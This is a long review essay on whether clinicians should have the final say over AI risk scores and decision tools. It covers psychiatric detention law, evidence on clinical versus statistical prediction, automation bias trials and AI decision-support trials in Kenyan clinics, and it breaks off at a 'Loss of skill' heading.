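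American states set their own tests for detaining people with mental illness, within limits set by the Supreme Court. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the court held that a state may not simply confine a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), it required clear and convincing evidence for indefinite commitment, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Florida permits an involuntary examination if a person with a mental illness is substantially likely to cause serious bodily harm in the near future "as evidenced by recent behavior", or in some cases of severe self-neglect. A computer-generated score based on last month's prescriptions and appointments would be weak evidence of either.

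Examining the patient gives the clinician information that the record lacks. She can ask whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, what has happened in the past few days and what has kept him alive. She can see whether he is intoxicated or psychotic, and speak to his family. Spittal and colleagues recommend covering the patient's history, problems that can be changed, upcoming events such as an anniversary or a court case, and sources of support. The clinician can also find out whether he would accept help at home or enter hospital voluntarily. If he would, there may be no legal grounds to detain him.

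None of this makes the clinician reliable at predicting suicide, but the legal test covers more than suicide risk. The patient also gets a chance to dispute conclusions drawn from the record.

A flag can still influence the decision. A doctor who sends a flagged patient home knows that the warning will be on record if the patient dies, while a needless detention is much less likely to come to light. Spittal and colleagues report concern in Britain and Australia that fear of blame already distracts clinicians from good care. Using model scores for outreach but not for detention assessments would reduce that pressure, but it would also deprive the assessing clinicians of information that might occasionally matter.

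### Suicidal messages to chatbots

Software is much better at recognising a suicidal message than at predicting a suicide, because the person has already written down what is wrong. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a system at a large American telehealth provider that checks patients' messages for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury. It searches for certain words, then uses a logistic regression to select messages to send to a crisis specialist. In a test on 102,471 messages in October 2022, it caught 98% of the potential crises, and 66% of its flags were correct. The typical wait for a specialist fell from nine hours to around ten minutes.

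ExecutiveGov reports that VA is also studying whether the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line can help identify imminent risk.

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT also look for signs of suicidal thinking, but they usually respond by giving the user a crisis line number, and the user has to make the call. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 model gave replies that met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The other 9% may include replies in which the model recognised the risk but responded poorly, so that figure is not comparable with the telehealth system's error rate.

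Some American states now restrict AI therapy, but a person in distress may turn to a general chatbot not sold as therapy. At the telehealth provider, a flagged message goes to a specialist who can contact the patient. A chatbot company may not know who the user is or where he lives, and usually no clinician will follow up if he ignores the crisis number.

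## Arguments for and against giving clinicians the final decision

Doctors' and nurses' organisations both want licensed clinicians to have the last word. The AMA wants this for insurers' refusals of care. National Nurses United's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet from an American nurses' union, supports a California bill that, as the union described it in March 2026, would go further. It would stop hospitals and clinics from using AI for any work that requires a licensed professional's judgment, including assessing patients and handing them over to the next shift. The World Health Organization's principles for AI in health also leave the final decision with humans, according to Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*

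Many developers sell their tools as support for clinicians, but the nurses' union says that Nvidia and Hippocratic AI have promoted $9-an-hour AI agents as replacements for nurses. Each side has money or authority at stake, so the merits of an argument matter more than its source.

### Facts the model lacks

A model can use only its inputs, and a clinician at the bedside often has more information. If an extra fact changes the risk, she should be free to override the model's estimate.

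In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so any sensible person would disregard its prediction. Similarly, a clinician on a ward might know that a patient's pulse is racing because the patient has just climbed the stairs.

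Meehl became better known for evidence against giving clinicians the final decision. He found about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with those of clinicians, and the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which suggests that meeting the patient does not always improve a prediction.

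Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* helps to explain these results. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the products. Dawes showed that even models with crude weights, such as equal ones, predicted better than experts who had the same numbers. Experts are good at knowing which facts matter but combine them inconsistently. This suggests using clinicians' observations as inputs to the model, as the CONCERN deterioration tool does with signs that nurses are worried.

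Overriding a formula often makes judgments less accurate because real exceptions are rare. In a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 judges used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients. The average judge was right 62% of the time and the best 67%, while a simple formula was right 70% of the time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed this and other work in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

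*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a recent study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. A hospital might find a similar split among its doctors if it recorded each override and what happened next.

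Emergency doctors seem to notice things that a score misses. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine inputs to estimate who needs hospital care. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups, with identical inputs for every patient in a group. No formula limited to those inputs can tell the patients in a group apart, so a doctor who can must be using other information. On average, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients within groups.

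Most of these groups contained only a handful of patients, so the researchers also devised a broader test. They call a group *S* "α-indistinguishable" if every model *f* in a chosen family satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

where *X* is the recorded information, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. In other words, none of the models can predict much about who in the group will do badly. The doctors' decisions still carried information within groups that simple decision trees could not separate. A more complex model might have found part of the same pattern, since the doctors may have been combining recorded facts in a subtler way. The scores were also highly competitive with the doctors overall, which favours using both.

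Whether an override counts as a mistake depends on which outcomes researchers measure. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) examined how doctors prescribe blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Guidelines relied on CHADS2, a score that adds points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over, diabetes and a previous stroke. The researchers found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

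But blood thinners also cause dangerous bleeding, which CHADS2 leaves out. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides by the same team, analyzes the records of about 112,000 VA patients. The patients with the most to gain from the drug also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding. More than 90% of doctors did better than the score if the drug adds more bleeding in patients who already bleed easily, but none did if the drug's harm is unrelated to its benefit. The trial data could not establish which assumption is right. The researchers now warn that following the score strictly could be worse than treating patients at random. These results are preliminary, but in many of the apparent mistakes in the first study, doctors may have been weighing a harm that the score leaves out.

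Some developers see overrides as useful data. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which has an author in industry, cites a review of studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. The paper argues that an override records what an expert preferred for a particular patient, and that developers should train models on it. People usually blame such rates on poor alerts and tired staff instead. Training on overrides is reasonable when the clinician has thought about the case, but a doctor who dismisses 40 alerts in a shift probably hasn't thought about each one. A model trained on her overrides would mostly learn which alerts she found annoying.

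Someone has to look at each patient before anything serious happens, in order to notice a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. This could be a bedside nurse who can stop the process and call a doctor. Having a clinician judge every case from scratch is harder to defend because, based on Dawes's evidence, she would often predict less accurately than the formula.

### The patient's values and consent

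A risk score does not include what the patient wants, so someone still has to ask her, however accurate the prediction is. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant.

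Some choices also change the person who makes them. A man offered a permanent breathing tube can learn his chance of surviving a year, but not how he will feel about that year once he is living it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on such "transformative" experiences and warns that a probability can make these decisions look more settled than they are. Ji mostly has careers and other life choices in mind.

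None of this shows that a clinician should decide, because the values belong to the patient and doctors are often bad at guessing them. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn reported in the *BMJ* in 2012 that doctors believed 71% of women with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Ji criticises debates about human oversight for centring on the professional and neglecting the person who has to live with the result.

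The patient therefore needs a conversation, but a doctor doesn't have to lead all of it. A nurse can explain the options and ask what matters most. Decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that set out the choices, also help. In a Cochrane review of about 200 studies, people who used them knew more and understood the risks more accurately. But patients soon ask clinical questions, such as whether they can try the smaller operation first. Consent also means little if the person who obtains it can't change the plan. So a clinician has to be available, even though the final decision is the patient's.

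This reasoning works less well when the patient has no say. Nobody can ask an unconscious woman with sepsis what she wants, so the doctor and her family have to judge. A detained psychiatric patient may have said clearly what he wants, but the law lets others overrule him. Respect for his values is then a reason to give him an advocate and a quick appeal rather than to trust the doctor who detained him.

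Patients might also want to know that software influenced the advice they received. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The survey did not measure whether this discomfort would lead them to choose a different treatment, and attitudes may have changed since. *Data over dialogue* (2025) considers the argument that, because of distrust of algorithms, doctors must disclose their use of AI to obtain informed consent. It finds no evidence so far that real patients or clinicians would consider this information relevant to a treatment decision when a clinician still makes the recommendation.

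### Someone to answer for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control. If it harms someone, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

Giving a licensed clinician the final decision seems to ensure that someone is accountable for it. National Nurses United points out that a regulatory board can discipline a nurse or doctor but not an AI system. The patient's family also knows whom to ask about it.

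The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks such arrangements can be deeply unfair. She calls the human's role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

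A doctor on a night shift could be in a similar position. She did not choose the sepsis tool or set its alert threshold, and she may have to check dozens of patients to find one who is about to develop sepsis. If she dismisses the alert for that patient, the record shows her name and when she dismissed it, but not that the hospital had too few staff to investigate every alert.

People can also follow an algorithm to avoid blame. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. A doctor may likewise expect less blame for a bad outcome if she followed the software than if she overrode it. The more a hospital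 blames individuals, the more reason she has to agree with the tool, and the less useful it is to give her the final decision.

Accountability includes several duties that different people can perform. A family that wants to know what happened needs to hear from someone who knew the patient. The hospital or the manufacturer can pay compensation. Professional discipline is fair only for things the clinician could control, which do not include the choice of software or, usually, the staffing. Gitau asks whether the clinician, the developer or the institution should be accountable for an error, and concludes that the question remains unsettled in both law and philosophy.

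Accountability requires that someone be responsible for every system, including a senior person who can switch it off. It justifies having a clinician decide each case only if she has the time and information to disagree with the system and her employer will support her when she does.

### Reasons that patients can contest

If a hospital detains a patient or an insurer refuses to pay for his treatment, he is entitled to know why. If he knows the reasons, he can point out mistakes, for example that the record confuses him with someone else or that an overdose was accidental. Many machine-learning models calculate a score from thousands of interacting numbers without giving reasons he could dispute, but a clinician can at least explain what persuaded her.

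The philosopher Alex John London challenged the demand for explanations in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, saying he would rather have an opaque tool with good test results than a transparent one without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation. In both cases, doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

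He is right about treatments a patient is free to refuse. A woman deciding whether to take antibiotics mainly needs to know how likely they are to help her and what harm they might do. Neither she nor her doctor has to understand every step of the calculation.

Detention and refusal of cover are different because someone imposes them on the man, who needs to know which facts counted against him, what standard the decision-maker applied and how to appeal. The comparison with aspirin doesn't apply here, because no one uses aspirin to establish a fact about him that he might dispute. A hospital could partly meet his need for an explanation by disclosing the inputs to a score and letting him correct them, even if the model remains opaque.

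One technical proposal is to tell people what would have changed the result. This is useful if they can act on it, for example by supplying a missing test, but not if a triage score ranks them too low for a ventilator because their organs are failing. Ji adds that such methods take the system's goal for granted. They might show a patient how to score higher, but they would not let him argue that ventilators should go to somebody other than the patients most likely to survive.

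A clinician who explains a decision may have made up her mind when she saw the score and found her reasons afterwards. Her involvement can also deprive the patient of some rights. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that certain protections in European data law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person who does very little. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

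People who want to contest a decision most need an independent person with the power to reverse it. A detained patient in England can apply to a tribunal that includes a judge and a doctor, and American patients can often take an insurer's refusal to an outside reviewer. But appeals protect only the people who use them, and KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. A sepsis patient cannot wait for an appeal. If most people will not or cannot appeal, the case for involving a clinician before the decision is made, rather than after it, is much stronger.

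### Catching the tool's errors

The most practical argument for giving clinicians the final decision is that they provide a second check. A clinician will notice some of the tool's mistakes and can stop them before they harm anyone.

She will also overturn some recommendations that were right. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that she reverses a wrong one and *o* the chance that she reverses a right one. If both kinds of error do equal harm, her review reduces the total only when

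*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A clinician who reverses 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones corrects 60 errors and adds 45, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If she reverses only 40% of the wrong ones, the total rises to 105. To reduce errors with this tool, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold rises as the tool becomes more accurate. If the tool were wrong only 2% of the time, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

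In a 2022 study, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Wilson and colleagues quote his claim that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the policies also do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and claim that the public is safe. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

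Green wrote about governments, and hospital staff often have more training and better access to the facts than government officials do. But his remedy also suits hospitals. He wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they rely on the oversight. A hospital could run a simulation with known errors planted among a tool's recommendations and count how many its doctors catch.

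Clinicians may also become less able to catch an AI's mistakes over time. Gitau describes software that identifies abnormal cells in bone marrow, built partly because specialists are scarce. As the software takes over routine slides, specialists see fewer of them and may lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. He recommends showing the software's confidence level, making it easy for specialists to disagree with it, and keeping them in practice.

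Reviewing each case is worthwhile when an error is hard to undo and obvious to anyone who knows the patient. Other errors are visible only in data from many patients. No doctor could have discovered from her own patients that the spending-based tool described earlier underestimated the needs of Black patients. Finding that bias took an analysis of nearly 50,000 people, and such analyses are a job for whoever supervises the system.

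### When no clinician is available

All of these arguments assume that a clinician is available to decide. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers in 2030, mostly in poorer countries. In 2024, more than 120 million Americans lived in areas that the federal government classed as short of mental health professionals. Requiring a clinician to approve treatment leaves some people in these places untreated.

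Suppose 1,000 people urgently need a drug, but only 400 can see a clinician in time. Clinicians make the right decision 95% of the time, and software acting alone does so 80% of the time. If the law requires a clinician to decide, 380 people get the drug. If software decides for everyone, 800 do. If clinicians treat the patients they can reach and software decides for the rest, 860 do. These totals leave out people who receive the drug needlessly, and counting them could reverse the result if the drug is dangerous.

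Opponents fear that poor patients will get software while richer patients keep their doctors. National Nurses United says that employers already use AI to justify dangerous staffing cuts. If that is true, the shortage is partly the employers' choice. A tool may also perform worse in the places that most need it, because developers rarely test it there, and a prediction is of little use in a clinic with no antibiotics. These are good reasons to require local testing and keep hiring clinicians. But they don't help a patient who is ill now, and it would be wrong to compare the software with a specialist he can't see.

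Clinicians can be involved without approving each case. A doctor can supervise several clinics by video. Doctors in the United States issue standing orders that authorise nurses or pharmacists to vaccinate anyone who meets written criteria. A similar order could let a nurse give a first dose of antibiotics when a tested tool and her own measurements agree, while she tries to reach a doctor.

The objection that requiring a clinician's decision limits access to care is strongest when treatment is urgent, fairly safe and wanted by the patient. It is almost irrelevant to detention. If no doctor is available to examine someone, the law usually leaves that person free, apart from short emergency powers, and a shortage of psychiatrists does not justify detaining anyone because of a risk score. Insurers could apply the same distinction by letting software approve claims on its own, since patients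 rarely need protection from an approval, and sending every proposed refusal to a clinician.

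## How well clinicians catch the errors of AI

Clinicians' review of an AI tool's output is useful only if they correct more errors than they add. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 50 wrong. Clinicians catch 80% of these errors and wrongly override 2% of the 950 correct outputs. They miss 10 errors and add 19, so the total falls from 50 to 29.

If clinicians see the tool's answer before they have thought about the case, and their catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 30 errors and still add 19. The total is 49, one fewer than the tool makes alone. With these figures, clinicians have to catch 38% of the tool's mistakes to offset the ones they add. Few hospitals could say whether their staff catch that many, because a wrong output that a doctor accepts looks the same in the record as a right one.

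### When clinician and tool make the same mistake

The catch rate depends heavily on whether the clinician and the tool misjudge the same patients. Suppose clinicians working alone would get 10% of the 1,000 cases wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, they would be right about 45 of the 50 cases it got wrong. If the same unusual symptoms mislead both, they might be right about only 20, even though their overall accuracy hasn't changed. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate tools should therefore prefer the one whose errors its doctors are more likely to notice.

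If clinicians alone are wrong in a share *c* of cases, the tool alone is wrong in a share *a*, and their errors have a correlation of *φ*, the share that both get wrong is

*ca* + *φ*√[*c*(1 − *c*)*a*(1 − *a*)]

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases, a language model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but it roughly doubles the number of mistakes that neither would notice.

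There are reasons to expect doctors and language models to make some of the same errors. Some cases are hard for both, and a language model learns from text that doctors wrote, so it may pick up their habits. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. But some causes of error are largely unrelated, such as fatigue in doctors and invented facts in language models. Amoei and colleagues also cite a study of 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

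Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a tool's before adopting it. Clinicians would judge a set of cases unaided, evaluators would run the model on the same information, and an expert panel would establish the right answers. The idea is sound, but it needs many cases. At the error rates in their example, even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Hardly any hospital could pay experts to settle 20,000 diagnoses, so hospitals would probably have to pool their results. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind.

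### Automation bias

An audit like this measures what clinicians think before they see the tool's answer. Seeing that answer can make their judgment worse, which is why automation bias is so damaging when clinicians serve as a second check.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known measurement, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

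When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These effects are large, but a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unlikely to reach a clinic. Rating an image in the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a newer study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images less closely. This suggests that some of them stopped searching sooner, rather than weighing the evidence and siding with the AI.

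False alarms can also mislead clinicians. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which had AI marks on harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers judged scans with these variations unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but both this study and Dratsch's suggest that experience helps, and the least experienced doctor is often the one on duty at night.

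Explanations might also help clinicians reject a tool's wrong answers by showing them why the tool is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when its prediction came with an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind it.

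The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could have been due to chance. The explanations often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians apparently missed this warning sign. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased.

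Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which about 70% did. The researchers gave one group correct advice and planted serious errors in the advice to the other.

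The doctors who got the flawed advice scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower, depending on the measure. Only three of the six cases had planted errors, so if the other three were unaffected, doctors did about 28 points worse on the flawed ones. The comparison group also had AI, so the trial measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice and doesn't show that these doctors would have done better without AI.

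### Clinicians, AI and the two together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as a clinician does when she accepts or rejects a diagnosis. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Most of the experiments were not about medicine, but later trials with doctors show a similar pattern.

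In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others answered first using ordinary reference works, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Two doctors who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

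In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 Chinese physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases. The physicians wrote some plans unaided, some with a searchable medical knowledge base and some with an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. Each plan received a score out of 100 for how fully it met the requirements that a panel of senior doctors had set for that patient.

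*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days among more than 9,000 patients.

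| Trial | Cases | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Written, from real patients | 75% | 87% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| Wang and colleagues | Written, lung cancer | 53 points | About 85 points | 66 points |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real patients | 2.0% treatment failure | Not tested | 2.2% treatment failure |

On written cases, doctors did better with AI's help but still scored lower than the AI alone. In Everett's trial, this gap was small and could be due to chance. Some of the doctors' improvement may have come from taking a second look, since the same doctors scored 75% on their first attempt and 82% later. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

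The gap in the lung cancer study is much larger. Thorough plans score higher, which favors software, although the AI's plans were shorter than the doctors'. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company behind the system. More than half of the doctors' improvement also came with a searchable knowledge base, which raised their score to 61 without any AI system, so some of the apparent benefit of AI comes from looking things up.

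Doctors can also trust a tool too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet using it did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. A radiologist who ignores good advice and follows bad advice can do no better with the AI than she would alone.

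Simulated consultations are closer to practice than written cases because the doctor has to ask the right questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. AI did not save time overall in the three studies that measured it.

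Some doctors now conclude that AI may soon provide better care alone than under a clinician's control. epocrates summarises an August 2026 *JAMA* article in which Emanuel and colleagues call this probable for five cognitive tasks. Results from written-case tests give this view some support, but many of the tests favour the software. Medical Economics reports that on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally have in a hospital. A written case also gives both the doctors and the software the relevant facts, so it can't test whether a clinician at the bedside would have noticed something that nobody wrote down.

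### What happened in the Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs the 16 clinics in the Kenyan trial, which are in and around Nairobi. Three studies at Penda followed what clinicians did with a language model's advice about real patients.

In the first study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked back at 1,469 visits from mid-2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and did not act on the other 48. They therefore avoided 42% of the potentially harmful advice, which is close to the catch rate that made the check nearly worthless in the invented example.

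Even that figure may overstate how often clinicians catch the model's errors. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the model, so some of the 48 may have avoided harmful advice only because they ignored its advice in general. But the model may not have influenced some of the 67. In about a third of the harmful responses, the model failed to mention a serious diagnosis. If the clinician's notes lacked it too, the clinician and the model had made the same mistake, which is not automation bias. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the model's advice, and in 118 visits the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes.

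Penda then redesigned the tool to check notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this version by researchers who included staff from OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across about 40,000 visits. The study counted errors that reviewers found in the notes.

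The randomised trial found no clear sign that patients did better with AI. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one busy clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, as saying that many common illnesses clear up without much treatment. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes.

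In the same trial, a red alert meant that the model had classed something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in only 28%.

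Clinicians who ignored an alert account for fewer than a third of the 716 unjustified responses, even if all of them were wrong to ignore it. The rest must have come from clinicians who followed the advice at least in part, probably making one change and leaving out another. So the main failure in this trial was that clinicians made too little use of good advice. There were only about 42 AI errors to catch in 1,000 alerts.

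Trials of this kind are still rare. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, five of which measured anything at the patient level. The sepsis trials described earlier also involved real patients, but they tested whether alerts improved care and did not measure whether staff caught false alerts.

### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Clinicians who receive many alerts, most of them useless, start to dismiss them without reading them. This response, called alert fatigue, is partly sensible, because a clinician who investigated every false alarm would have no time for patients. But it also leads clinicians to dismiss the rare alert that matters.

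Ancker and colleagues measured alert fatigue in 2017 using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each extra one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The reminders came from simple rules, but there's no obvious reason machine-learning alerts would be less tiring.

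Checking takes time that hospitals rarely set aside. A doctor who gets 40 alerts in a shift and takes three minutes to review each one properly needs two hours. If she has only 20 minutes, each alert gets 30 seconds, enough to read it but hardly enough to examine the patient. Visits in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without the AI, so clinicians had to fit the extra reading into the same amount of time.

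People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in a working breast-screening service in 2013. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal flow of images, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

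When an AI tool makes fewer errors, the remaining ones may be harder to catch. The published trials tested language models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models are generally more accurate. As accuracy rises, a doctor must also catch a larger share of the errors to offset the correct outputs she wrongly overturns, because there are more correct outputs to overturn.

### Loss of skill

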